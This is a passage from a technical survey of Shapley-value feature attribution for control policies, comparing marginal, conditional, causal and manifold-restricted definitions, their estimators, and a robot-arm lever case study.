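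This distance check needs no true attributions, so an engineer could run it on a controller's recorded states before trusting KernelSHAP.

### Learning the fill, or skipping it

Frye and colleagues propose two methods that use neural networks, which can learn relationships that a covariance matrix misses. One method generates values for the absent inputs, and the other estimates $v(S)$ without generating any.

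The generative method is a variational autoencoder with an extra part. An encoder $q$ compresses a full state into a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder $p$ reconstructs the state from them. A second encoder, $r$, sees only the known inputs and learns to give the same $z$ as the first. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\bigr)$$

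where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The second penalises disagreement between the encoders, and the third keeps $z$ close to a simple distribution $p_0$, such as a standard normal. To compute $v(S)$, one draws $z$ from $r$, decodes it into a complete state, runs the model on that state, and averages over many draws.

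The other method trains a surrogate, a second network $g$ that predicts the model's output from the known inputs $x_S$ alone. The surrogate is trained on recorded states and random coalitions to minimise the average of $\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2$. The conditional $v(S)$ minimises this error, so a well-trained $g(x_S)$ estimates it. Frye and colleagues mark absent inputs with −1, a value that never appears in their data, and the surrogate learns to treat it as "unknown". Training needs the model's outputs only at recorded states.

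They scored both methods, and the marginal fill, with the same squared error on test data:

| Data | Marginal fill | Generative | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, 10 yes/no inputs | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone, 8 measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income, 13 inputs | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The score can't reach zero, because a few known inputs don't determine the output. With ten yes/no inputs, the data contain enough exact matches to estimate the conditional values directly, and these estimates score 0.0436. On that data set, the surrogate closed about 97% of the gap between the marginal fill and the optimum, and the generative method closed about half.

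The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. But each new model needs its own surrogate, while one generative model can be reused for every model trained on the same data. Reusing the generative model matters less in control, where retraining the policy also changes the data.

This score measures closeness to the conditional value, so a marginal fill is bound to score badly when inputs are correlated. In another experiment, which used a different standard, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 inputs, each a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five inputs were noisy readings of the opposite bit. A tree-based outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five inputs got the five largest attributions. With marginal values,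 a quarter of the explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Explanations with conditional values failed far less often.

The marginal fill failed because it creates outliers. It joins part of a row of zeros to part of a row of ones, and the detector reacts to the mixture even when none of the five odd inputs is in the coalition. This evidence is stronger than the scores because it doesn't define the conditional value as the truth. It still depends on the assumption that an explanation should identify what is odd about the data point. Someone who wants to know which inputs the detector's trees rely on could reject that assumption.

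### Time, sample size and the number of coalitions

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches and many variants on eight Gaussian inputs with correlations up to 0.9, using 1,000 training rows and explaining 250 states. The methods that assume a Gaussian or similar distribution were usually the most accurate, as expected, since the inputs were Gaussian. Fitting a separate regression for each coalition worked very well if the regression had the same form as the model. For example, linear regressions were best for a purely linear model but did poorly when the model multiplied inputs together.

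In the linear setting, surrogate methods were among the least accurate and generative methods were in the middle, whereas Frye and colleagues ranked surrogates above generative methods. One possible reason is that 1,000 rows are too few for a single network to learn 254 coalitions. The two studies also used different measures, as Frye and colleagues scored $v(S)$ and Olsen and colleagues scored the attributions. For data of unknown distribution, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative method or a regression similar in form to the model, which for a neural policy would presumably be another neural network.

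In one of their experiments, conditioning added little computing time. The marginal fill took 36 minutes of processor time and the Gaussian fill took 37. Nearly all of that time went to 15.9 million runs of the model being explained, which was slow. The same number of runs of a linear model took about three seconds. Frye and colleagues' surrogate took 14 hours to train, including a search for good settings, and then explained all 250 states in two seconds. Anyone who wants an explanation at every control step might accept the long training in exchange for fast explanations.

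Methods that fit one model per coalition need 254 models for eight inputs and 2,046 for the Hopper. For the Ant, they could cover only a sample of the coalitions.

Most of these estimators are now available in one R package with a Python version, which Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe in *shapr*. It lets the user choose a different estimator for each coalition size, and it reports Frye and colleagues' score with every explanation. The score works as a ranking because, on average over states and coalitions,

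$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr]$$

The left side is the error we want to measure, but the true $v$ is unknown. The first term on the right is the score, which we can compute, and the last term is the same for every estimator. A lower score therefore means a better estimate of $v$, but we can't tell from the score alone how accurate the best method is. A better estimate of $v$ doesn't guarantee more accurate attributions, because errors in $v(S)$ can cancel or add up in the Shapley formula, but Olsen and colleagues found that methods with low scores generally had accurate attributions.

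Sampling too few coalitions adds a separate error. In an example from Jullum and colleagues, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals from seven inputs, and the package explains its predictions using 40 of the 128 coalitions. For one day, temperature gets an attribution of −585 rentals, with a standard deviation of 419 from the choice of coalitions alone. For models with more than five inputs, the package by default adds coalitions in rounds until this uncertainty is small relative to the spread of the attributions. It also draws coalitions in complementary pairs and corrects their weights. According to Jullum and colleagues, these two changes match the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

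Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, report errors up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's on eight data sets. Better sampling of this kind doesn't change $v(S)$, so when missing inputs are filled in from their marginal distribution, it only converges to the marginal Shapley value with fewer samples.

### When the conditional model is wrong

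A conditional estimate is only as good as the model of the inputs behind it, and for a badly behaved policy a small mistake can have a large effect. Suppose a fitted model has almost learned that the cart's two tilt sensors agree. When one reads +1, it fills in +1 for the other with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05. The amplifying policy, $5x_1-4x_2$, then gives

$$v(\{1\})=0.95\times1+0.05\times9=1.4,\qquad v(\{2\})=0.95\times1+0.05\times(-9)=0.5$$

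The attributions are (0.95, 0.05), although the true conditional values are (0.5, 0.5). For an error probability $\varepsilon$, the gap between the two attributions is $18\varepsilon$, and KernelSHAP's (5, −4) is the case $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$. Any method that fills in absent inputs runs this risk, because each wrong fill gives the policy a state where its output is arbitrary. A surrogate is trained only on the two real states, so its training data never include the forces of 9 and −9. It can still be inaccurate, but the policy's off-distribution behaviour doesn't magnify its errors.

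None of the estimators above comes with an estimate of how far its result may be from the true conditional value. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, constructs confidence intervals for a related quantity, the importance of an input over all states. Let $V(S)=-\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-v(S;X))^2]$, where $v(S;X)$ is the conditional mean of the output $f(X)$ given the values of the known inputs $S$ in state $X$. The importance of an input is its Shapley value in the game $V$, which is the average reduction in mean squared error when that input is added to the known inputs.

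Squaring the difference between $f$ and an estimate of $v$ from $B$ random fills would overstate the error, because the noise in the estimate adds the variance of the output divided by $B$. Gnasso splits the fills into two halves, averages each half to get $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and uses the product $(f-\hat v_a)(f-\hat v_b)$. The halves are independent, so the noise cancels on average. It fits a Gaussian copula on one part of the data and computes these products on the rest, rotating the parts so that every row is used once. The final importance is an average over rows, and its standard error is calculated from the spread across rows. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* does something similar for marginal values.

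With 500 rows and five independent Gaussian inputs, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of the simulations. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%, and more data did not improve it. The estimates were still accurate with enough data, but the standard errors were too small. In another simulation, two inputs were more tightly linked at low values than at high ones, which a Gaussian copula can't represent. The intervals for those inputs contained the true importance in 80% and 88% of the runs.

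For correlations of about 0.9 and above, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of inputs, or estimating the standard error by resampling the data. The correlation between two encoders on the same joint is well above 0.9. The theory also assumes that the rows are independent draws, but consecutive states of a running controller are not independent. Ten thousand states from a few minutes of walking contain much less information than ten thousand independent ones, so a confidence interval that ignores the dependence will usually be too narrow.

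## An input the model never reads: which Shapley value is the right one

A vehicle sets its speed according to the gap to the car ahead, which it measures with a radar and a camera. Let $x_1$ be the radar reading and $x_2$ the camera reading. Both are Gaussian, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. Suppose training has left the camera's weight at zero, so the policy is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the output is the speed above or below average.

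The marginal and conditional definitions agree on three of the four coalitions: $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1\})=x_1$ and $v(\{1,2\})=x_1$. They differ when only the camera reading is known. The marginal definition averages over all radar readings and gives $v(\{2\})=0$. The conditional definition uses the camera reading to predict the radar reading and gives $v(\{2\})=r\,x_2$. The marginal Shapley values are therefore

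$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-0)=x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-r\,x_2)=x_1-\frac{r\,x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(r\,x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{r\,x_2}{2}$$

With $r=0.9$ and both readings at 1, KernelSHAP gives (1, 0) and the conditional values are (0.55, 0.45), so the conditional method gives 45% of the credit to a camera that the network does not use. If the radar reads 0.4 and the camera reads 1, the conditional values are (−0.05, 0.45), and the camera's attribution exceeds the entire output of 0.4. The camera gets the larger attribution in absolute value whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $r\,x_2$. This happens in a fraction $\arcsin(r)/\pi$ of all states, which is 36% at $r=0.9$ and approaches half as $r$ approaches 1.

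None of this violates the null-player condition, because adding the camera to the empty coalition changes $v$ from 0 to $r\,x_2$. Researchers disagree about whether the condition should apply to $f$ instead.

### The case for giving it nothing

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that crediting an unread input confuses correlation with cause. They separate a quantity in the world from the number that reaches the program. The gap to the car ahead influences both sensor readings, but as far as the program is concerned, each input affects only the output. If someone sets the radar input to 1 by hand, the camera input keeps its usual distribution. In Judea Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a value set by intervention,

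$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal characteristic function. The argument needs no causal model of the road, because it assumes only that the inputs of a program cause its output.

They also tested both definitions on linear models, where they took an input's correct attribution to be its weight times its distance from its mean. KernelSHAP came closer to this target than the conditional estimates did, both on simulated Gaussian data and on recordings from smartphone motion sensors. But for a linear model this target is the marginal Shapley value, so the tests show that the package computes that value accurately without showing that it is the right one to compute. Aas and colleagues measured error from the conditional value in their simulations, so their results don't show which value is right either.

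Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach the same conclusion from axioms stated for the model $f$ instead of the game $v$. Their version of the null-player condition, Dummy, requires zero attribution for any input that never changes $f$, and conditional values fail it. Another condition is that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not lower its attribution. They show that conditional values fail this too, using $f=100x+y$ and three equally likely states $(x,y)$: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. It falls because $y=1$ also occurs in the state where the output is only 1, so learning that $y=1$ lowers the expected output. An engineer who read the sign as the direction of $y$'s influence would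 get it backwards. Between the same two states, the marginal attribution of $y$ rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

Their claim that conditional values also break linearity is weaker. In their example, $y$ gets an attribution of 22.5 from a function that reads only $y$, but 13.25 from the sum of that function and one that reads only $x$. However, they explain each function with a single input and the sum with two. If both inputs are included in all three explanations, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first function and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. The example therefore shows again that an unread input takes attribution away from the others.

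Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a practical objection. In continuous data, each recorded value may occur only once, so knowing any one input identifies the whole row. The first input added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every input an equal share, whatever the model does. A usable conditional estimate has to treat similar rows as matches. In their test on diabetes data, the attributions changed with how similar the rows had to be.

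Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, takes the absent inputs from a single chosen state. Averaging it over randomly drawn baseline states gives the marginal value, which therefore satisfies Dummy too. For debugging, one baseline can be more useful than an average. An engineer could use the state from the control step just before the vehicle braked as the baseline, and the attributions would then add up to the change in the command. Each mixed state would combine inputs from two real states but could still be off-distribution.

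### The case for giving it credit

A Shapley value of zero can hide how a model behaves. Frye and colleagues point out that if one input can be calculated from the others, someone can replace that input in the model with the calculation. The model then no longer reads the input but gives the same output in every state that actually occurs.

Their two census networks, which predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, come close to this case. They made the second by training the first further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex, and the two made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Sex had a marginal importance of zero in the second network, but the conditional values were similar for both. An auditor with only the marginal values would have concluded that the dependence on sex was gone, even though almost nobody's prediction had changed.

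Frye and colleagues also show that as a classifier's probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional $v(S)$ approaches the probability of the outcome given the known inputs. To check this on their drug-use data, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 coalitions of inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input agreed with its conditional importance in a single forest trained on all the inputs. A control policy has no true label to predict, so its conditional values indicate how well each reading predicts the policy's own action.

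### Two questions about the same action

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither definition is right in general. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should use marginal values, and someone who uses the model to study the world may prefer conditional ones.

For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This had to happen because the model is linear in the log-odds, so setting an input to its average removes exactly its marginal value.

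For the second purpose, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional value found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value, because conditional values also credit genes that the Lasso dropped. But the marginal ranking also improved when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours.

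A third experiment shows a drawback of crediting unread inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues predicted mortality from four inputs, including waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the inputs to be explained, but not to the model. Body mass index received credit, and the importance of the other inputs fell. A conditional explanation therefore depends on which unread quantities the analyst includes.

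In control, an engineer tracing a fault needs to know which inputs can change the command. If the vehicle follows too closely, replacing the camera would make no difference, yet conditional values of (0.55, 0.45) give the engineer a reason to inspect it. The causal argument of Janzing and colleagues suits this task because a faulty sensor changes one input without changing the others. Apart from sampling error, a nonzero marginal value proves that the network reads the input, whereas a nonzero conditional value does not. The size of a marginal value is less reliable, because it may depend on the policy's output in states that never occur.

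An operator who asks what information drove an action may instead want to know which readings would have let them predict it. Crediting the camera then makes sense. Its reading alone raises the best guess of the speed from 0 to 0.9, and the Shapley value halves this gain because the camera adds nothing once the radar reading is known. The argument of Frye and colleagues applies here, since the operator cares about the information and not about which sensor supplies it. But "drove" also suggests a cause, so an operator who hears that the camera contributed 45% may well believe that covering it would slow the vehicle, which is false.

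Either person might instead ask what would happen if something in the world changed. The answer depends on why the inputs are correlated. Causal Shapley values set the known inputs by intervention in a stated causal model, so any inputs they influence change too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that in linear models with two inputs, these values equal the marginal ones if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional ones if the inputs influence each other. The radar and camera readings have a common cause, the gap, so the causal value of the unread camera is zero.

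*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* rejects the choice between definitions. It argues that dividing up a payoff is the wrong way to formulate the questions people want explanations to answer, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each definition is meaningful in its proper context. The engineer's question about which inputs the network reads seems to be one of those narrow settings.

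### ManifoldShap: discarding unrealistic states

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in the absent inputs by intervention and then discards every mixed state outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic states. When setting one input leaves the others' distribution unchanged, as in KernelSHAP,

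$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr)}$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a state inside $Z$ and 0 otherwise. The region can contain all states whose estimated probability density exceeds a threshold, or a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic inputs can define it. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, then $v(S)$ differs by at most $\delta$ for every coalition, however much they disagree elsewhere.

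Their main simulation uses the function from the vehicle example, $f=x_1$, with a correlation of 0.85. They also built an altered model that adds $5x_2$ outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Both models had zero test error. They compared ManifoldShap with conditional values and with what they call interventional values, a family that includes marginal values as a special case. For 500 states, they recorded how often each method gave the larger attribution to $x_2$.

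| Method | Model reads only $x_1$ | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| Conditional | over 30% | above ManifoldShap's rate |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The conditional result for the unaltered model matches the formula above, since $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi$ is 32%. For the altered model, Taufiq and colleagues still consider zero the correct attribution for $x_2$, because they think a model should be defined mainly by its behaviour on real data. An engineer preparing for sensor faults would disagree, since a fault could put the vehicle in the states where the altered model reads $x_2$.

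They also tested deliberate concealment on two real data sets, one of criminal defendants and one of crime in US communities. Each classifier used only race on realistic inputs and two invented columns, correlated with race, on unrealistic ones. Both marginal and conditional values ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented column first. However, the classifiers changed their behaviour at the boundary of the same region $Z$ that ManifoldShap used. Nobody can draw the boundary that precisely for a trained controller, because nobody knows in advance where its outputs become erratic.

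Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less accurate about causes when the realistic states form a thin or sparse set, as they often do for controllers. For the cart with two tilt sensors, ManifoldShap discards the impossible states and therefore equals the conditional value, giving (0.5, 0.5) even if the policy reads just one sensor. If only the pendulum's cosine or only its sine is known, the denominator is zero or close to it unless $Z$ allows some tolerance. A wide tolerance brings back the states that the method was meant to exclude, while a narrow one again gives credit to unread inputs.

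### Dilution, proxies and changing signs

Two 2026 papers make the case against conditional values more precise. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) study programs that detect malicious files from correlated measurements of each file. They prove three results about conditional values, all of which also apply to controllers.

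Unread inputs can dilute the credit of an input the model reads. Suppose $m$ inputs each reveal the same hidden quantity, and the model reads only one of them. Whichever input joins a coalition first reveals everything, and each is first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit, including the $m-1$ unread ones. If the vehicle's input list contained four exact but unread copies of the radar reading, the radar's share would fall to a fifth.

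*Proxy credit.* Exact copies are not necessary. If the model computes $g(B)$ from input $B$ and ignores input $R$, then for a state with $R=\rho$ the unread input gets

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(B)\mid R=\rho\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(B)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

With $g(B)=B$ and Gaussian inputs, this is the camera's $r\,x_2/2$.

By the same formula, the sign of an unread input's attribution depends on the data. If the correlation between the camera and the radar changed from 0.9 to −0.9, the camera's credit in the state (1, 1) would change from 0.45 to −0.45, even if the network stayed the same. The correlation between two sensors that measure the same gap is unlikely to change sign, but the correlation between distance and speed could after retraining, because it depends partly on the policy.

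A supporter of conditional values could accept all three results. If an explanation is meant to measure information, then redundant inputs should share credit, and the explanation should change when the correlation does. The results count against conditional values only if someone reads those values as a description of how the network works, which is how Mohseni and colleagues say analysts use SHAP.

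Their measurements are harder to interpret. They paired 20 inputs of a tree-based detector with exact copies. The total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% that the dilution result predicts for $m=2$. With as many as 100 copies, the loss settled at 40–50% instead of approaching 100%. In a second detector, built with XGBoost, some groups of inputs lost over 80% of their attribution and others gained. Neither detector's accuracy changed.

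Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the plateau by saying that the trees split on only a few of the copies. A tree can split on a new column only if someone refits it after adding the column. The models therefore seem to have changed along with the explanations and to have read some of the copies. If so, the experiment shows how training distributes a model's use of redundant inputs, but does not test the dilution result, which assumes a model that ignores the copies.

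### When retraining reverses the ranking

That behaviour of training is the subject of the other paper. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs by overall importance can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: the ranking agrees with the importance values of the model it describes.
- Stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
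- Complete: it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

The proof needs only the assumption that, for any two correlated inputs A and B, training can produce one good model that relies more on A and another that relies more on B. This is called the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one input above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A above B for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on B. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

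Caraker and colleagues derive the Rashomon property for groups of inputs that are equally correlated with one another and interchangeable in the data. To estimate how unevenly importance is divided within a group, they make further assumptions, such as that an input's importance in a tree model is proportional to the number of splits that use it. For boosted trees, these assumptions make the favoured input $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as another in its group, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or about 5 times as important at a correlation of 0.9. For neural networks, the imbalance depends on the initial weights.

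The cart satisfies the Rashomon property under marginal values, since a policy that reads only sensor 1 has values (1, 0) and one that reads only sensor 2 has values (0, 1). Caraker and colleagues add that switching to conditional values does not solve the problem when the inputs have equal causal effects. For the cart, conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) under both policies, which is stable but leaves the sensors tied.

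They stress that the theorem is "not a criticism of SHAP", which correctly computes Shapley values for each model. The problem is drawing general conclusions from one trained model. They propose averaging the importance values of many retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable inputs. They report that fewer than 1% of rankings flip with at least 25 models.

This average does not help an engineer debugging the network installed in a vehicle, who needs to know what that network does. If retraining produces a network that reads different sensors, the ranking should change. Stability matters more to someone writing a manual that says which sensor the vehicle mainly relies on, since the next software update could make the statement false. Averaging is also harder to justify for policies than for classifiers. Retrained classifiers can share one data set, but each retrained policy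 visits its own states, so the average would mix differences between networks with differences between their background data.

### Naming the characteristic function

A reader cannot tell from the number alone whether an attribution of 0.45 means that the network reads an input or only that the input is correlated with one it reads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore proposes a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, which includes stating assumptions such as the characteristic function. Mohseni and colleagues also ask papers to state the data distribution explicitly. A paper that applies KernelSHAP to a policy would need to say that the absent inputs are drawn from their marginal distribution, and which policy was running when the background data were recorded.

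## A robot arm moving a lever: KernelSHAP against causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values require the analyst to state which inputs influence which. For a robot arm, much of this is known from its construction. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) therefore compares causal Shapley values with KernelSHAP on a policy that controls a real arm.

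The comparison followed a puzzling result from an earlier study of the same arm and task. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a policy with 20 inputs and explained it with Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The lever's current and target angles got the most credit, which made sense, but the arm's joint angles got surprisingly little, even though three of the policy's four outputs move those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the independence assumption was the cause.

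### The arm, the lever and the policy

The robot, an OpenMANIPULATOR-X, has four joints and a gripper. The policy does not control the joint that turns the arm about its base, because simple trigonometry gives its correct angle. In each episode, the arm must move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. Both angles lie between −1 and 1 radian and differ by at least 0.4 radians.

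The policy has eight inputs:

- $q_1,q_2,q_3$, the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist
- $q_4$, the distance between the gripper's two fingers
- $d_x,d_z$, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the base of the lever
- $\theta_{\text{lever}}$ and $\theta_{\text{target}}$, the lever's current and target angles

Actions 1 to 3 turn the shoulder, elbow and wrist by a chosen amount. Action 4 opens the gripper if its value is zero or positive and closes the gripper if its value is negative.

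Remman and colleagues trained the policy with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which uses two networks, the policy itself and one that estimates how much return an action will bring. The training procedure uses this estimate to adjust the policy. The reward is −1 at every step until the lever is within 0.025 radians (about 1.4°) of the target, and 0 once it is there. An untrained arm almost never gets that close, so it would learn nothing from most attempts. Hindsight experience replay solves this by storing extra copies of each step with the target replaced by an angle the lever reached later in the same episode, so a failed attempt at one target becomes a successful example for another.

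In the earlier study, training took 1,500 episodes in PyBullet, a fast simulator, and 300 in Gazebo, a slower and more accurate one. The comparison used the same procedure with fewer inputs. Remman and colleagues did not train the policy on the real arm, but they ran it there for 15 test episodes. They chose three moments from episodes 1 and 3 to explain, and used the other 13 episodes as background data.

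The joint angles determine where the gripper is. In the earlier study's real set-up, the arm and the lever were attached to the same wooden plate, so the joint angles also determined the distances $d_x$ and $d_z$. KernelSHAP breaks this link whenever it keeps the joint angles but takes the distances from another moment, so the resulting state describes an arm whose lever has moved.

Such states never occur on the real arm, but Remman and Lekkas did move the lever's base between episodes in simulation. If the later study did the same, its network was trained on some such states, unlike the cart's policy, which was never trained on sensor readings that disagreed. The distances were also useful to the network, because in simulation the joint angles alone were not enough to locate the lever.

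### Setting an input instead of observing it

The characteristic function of causal Shapley values is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

where the "do" applies to the physical quantities, and not just to the numbers that reach the program. Setting the joint angles moves the gripper, so the distances change too. Setting the distances, for instance by moving the lever's base, leaves the joints where they are. Conditional values use the correlation in both directions, so they would also infer the joint angles from the distances.

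*Causal Shapley Values* shows the appeal of this definition with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both with a temperature of about 13 °C. The marginal values were nearly the same for the two days, with most of the credit going to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. Causal values include the effect of season on temperature, so the credit was shared between season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

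When input $i$ joins coalition $S$ in this calculation, the model receives the actual value of $i$, and the absent inputs that $i$ influences may shift. Writing $R$ for the inputs that are still absent, one can split the change in $v$ into these two effects:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_{S\cup i})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

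KernelSHAP draws $X_R$ from the same distribution whatever the known inputs are, so its indirect effect is always zero and marginal values represent only direct effects. Remman and colleagues say this correctly in their introduction but later mistakenly write that marginal values "only represent indirect effects". The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2022), again uses "direct".

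Few people can write down a complete causal model, so *Causal Shapley Values* asks only for a partial causal ordering. This is a list of groups of inputs in which each group may influence the groups after it. For each group, the user also says whether its inputs are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. To compute $v(S)$, the program fills in the absent inputs as follows:

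1. Go through the groups from first to last.
2. Draw each group's absent inputs given all the inputs in earlier groups, whether those are known or have just been drawn.
3. If the inputs in a group influence one another, take account of the known inputs in that group too. If they have a common cause, ignore them.
4. Ignore the known inputs in later groups, since an effect does not change its cause.
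5. Run the model on the completed state, and average over many draws.

Remman and colleagues used the ordering

$$\theta_{\text{target}}\;\to\;(q_1,q_2,q_3)\;\to\;(q_4,d_x,d_z)\;\to\;\theta_{\text{lever}}$$

and assumed no common causes. If only the joint angles are known, the program draws the target without regard to them. It then draws a gripper opening and distances that fit the joint angles, and finally a lever angle that fits everything before it. KernelSHAP would instead copy all five absent inputs from one recorded row. If only the distances are known, the causal method draws the joint angles without regard to them. That state can be just as far off-distribution as KernelSHAP's.

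Even the distances that should follow from the joint angles may match those angles only roughly. Remman translated the code for *Causal Shapley Values* from R into Python, and the original code draws inputs from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The gripper's position depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles, and a Gaussian can only approximate that dependence as a linear one.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional characteristic function but uses causal knowledge to restrict the average to orders of arrival in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry condition and keeps the other three. A cause then gets full credit for whatever it reveals about its effects. In the paper's census example, a person's sex had a fairly small conditional value for predicting income but the largest asymmetric value of any input,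 because it joined before marital status, occupation and working hours, and it helps to predict all of them.

Adding a causal link that has no effect on the data can abruptly change asymmetric values. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of two independent yes/no inputs and a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". For an output of 1, each input gets 1/4. If the analyst adds a zero-strength causal link from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each. This matters for the arm because Remman and colleagues had to put the target angle first in their ordering, although they believed it influenced no other input.

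Both methods are now available in the *shapr* package that Jullum and colleagues describe, which also takes a partial ordering from the user.

### When one input is computed from another

A small example in *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) makes it possible to calculate how much credit should move from the distances to the joint angles. The input $x_1$ takes each whole number from 1 to 8 equally often, and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up, so their averages are 4.5 and 2.5. The model is $\alpha x_1+\beta x_2$. The table applies the paper's formulas to the state (8, 4) for three choices of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

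| Model | KernelSHAP | Causal, $x_1\to x_2$ | Each input reveals the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | (3.5, 1.5) | (4.25, 0.75) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| $x_1$ only | (3.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | (1.75, 1.75) |

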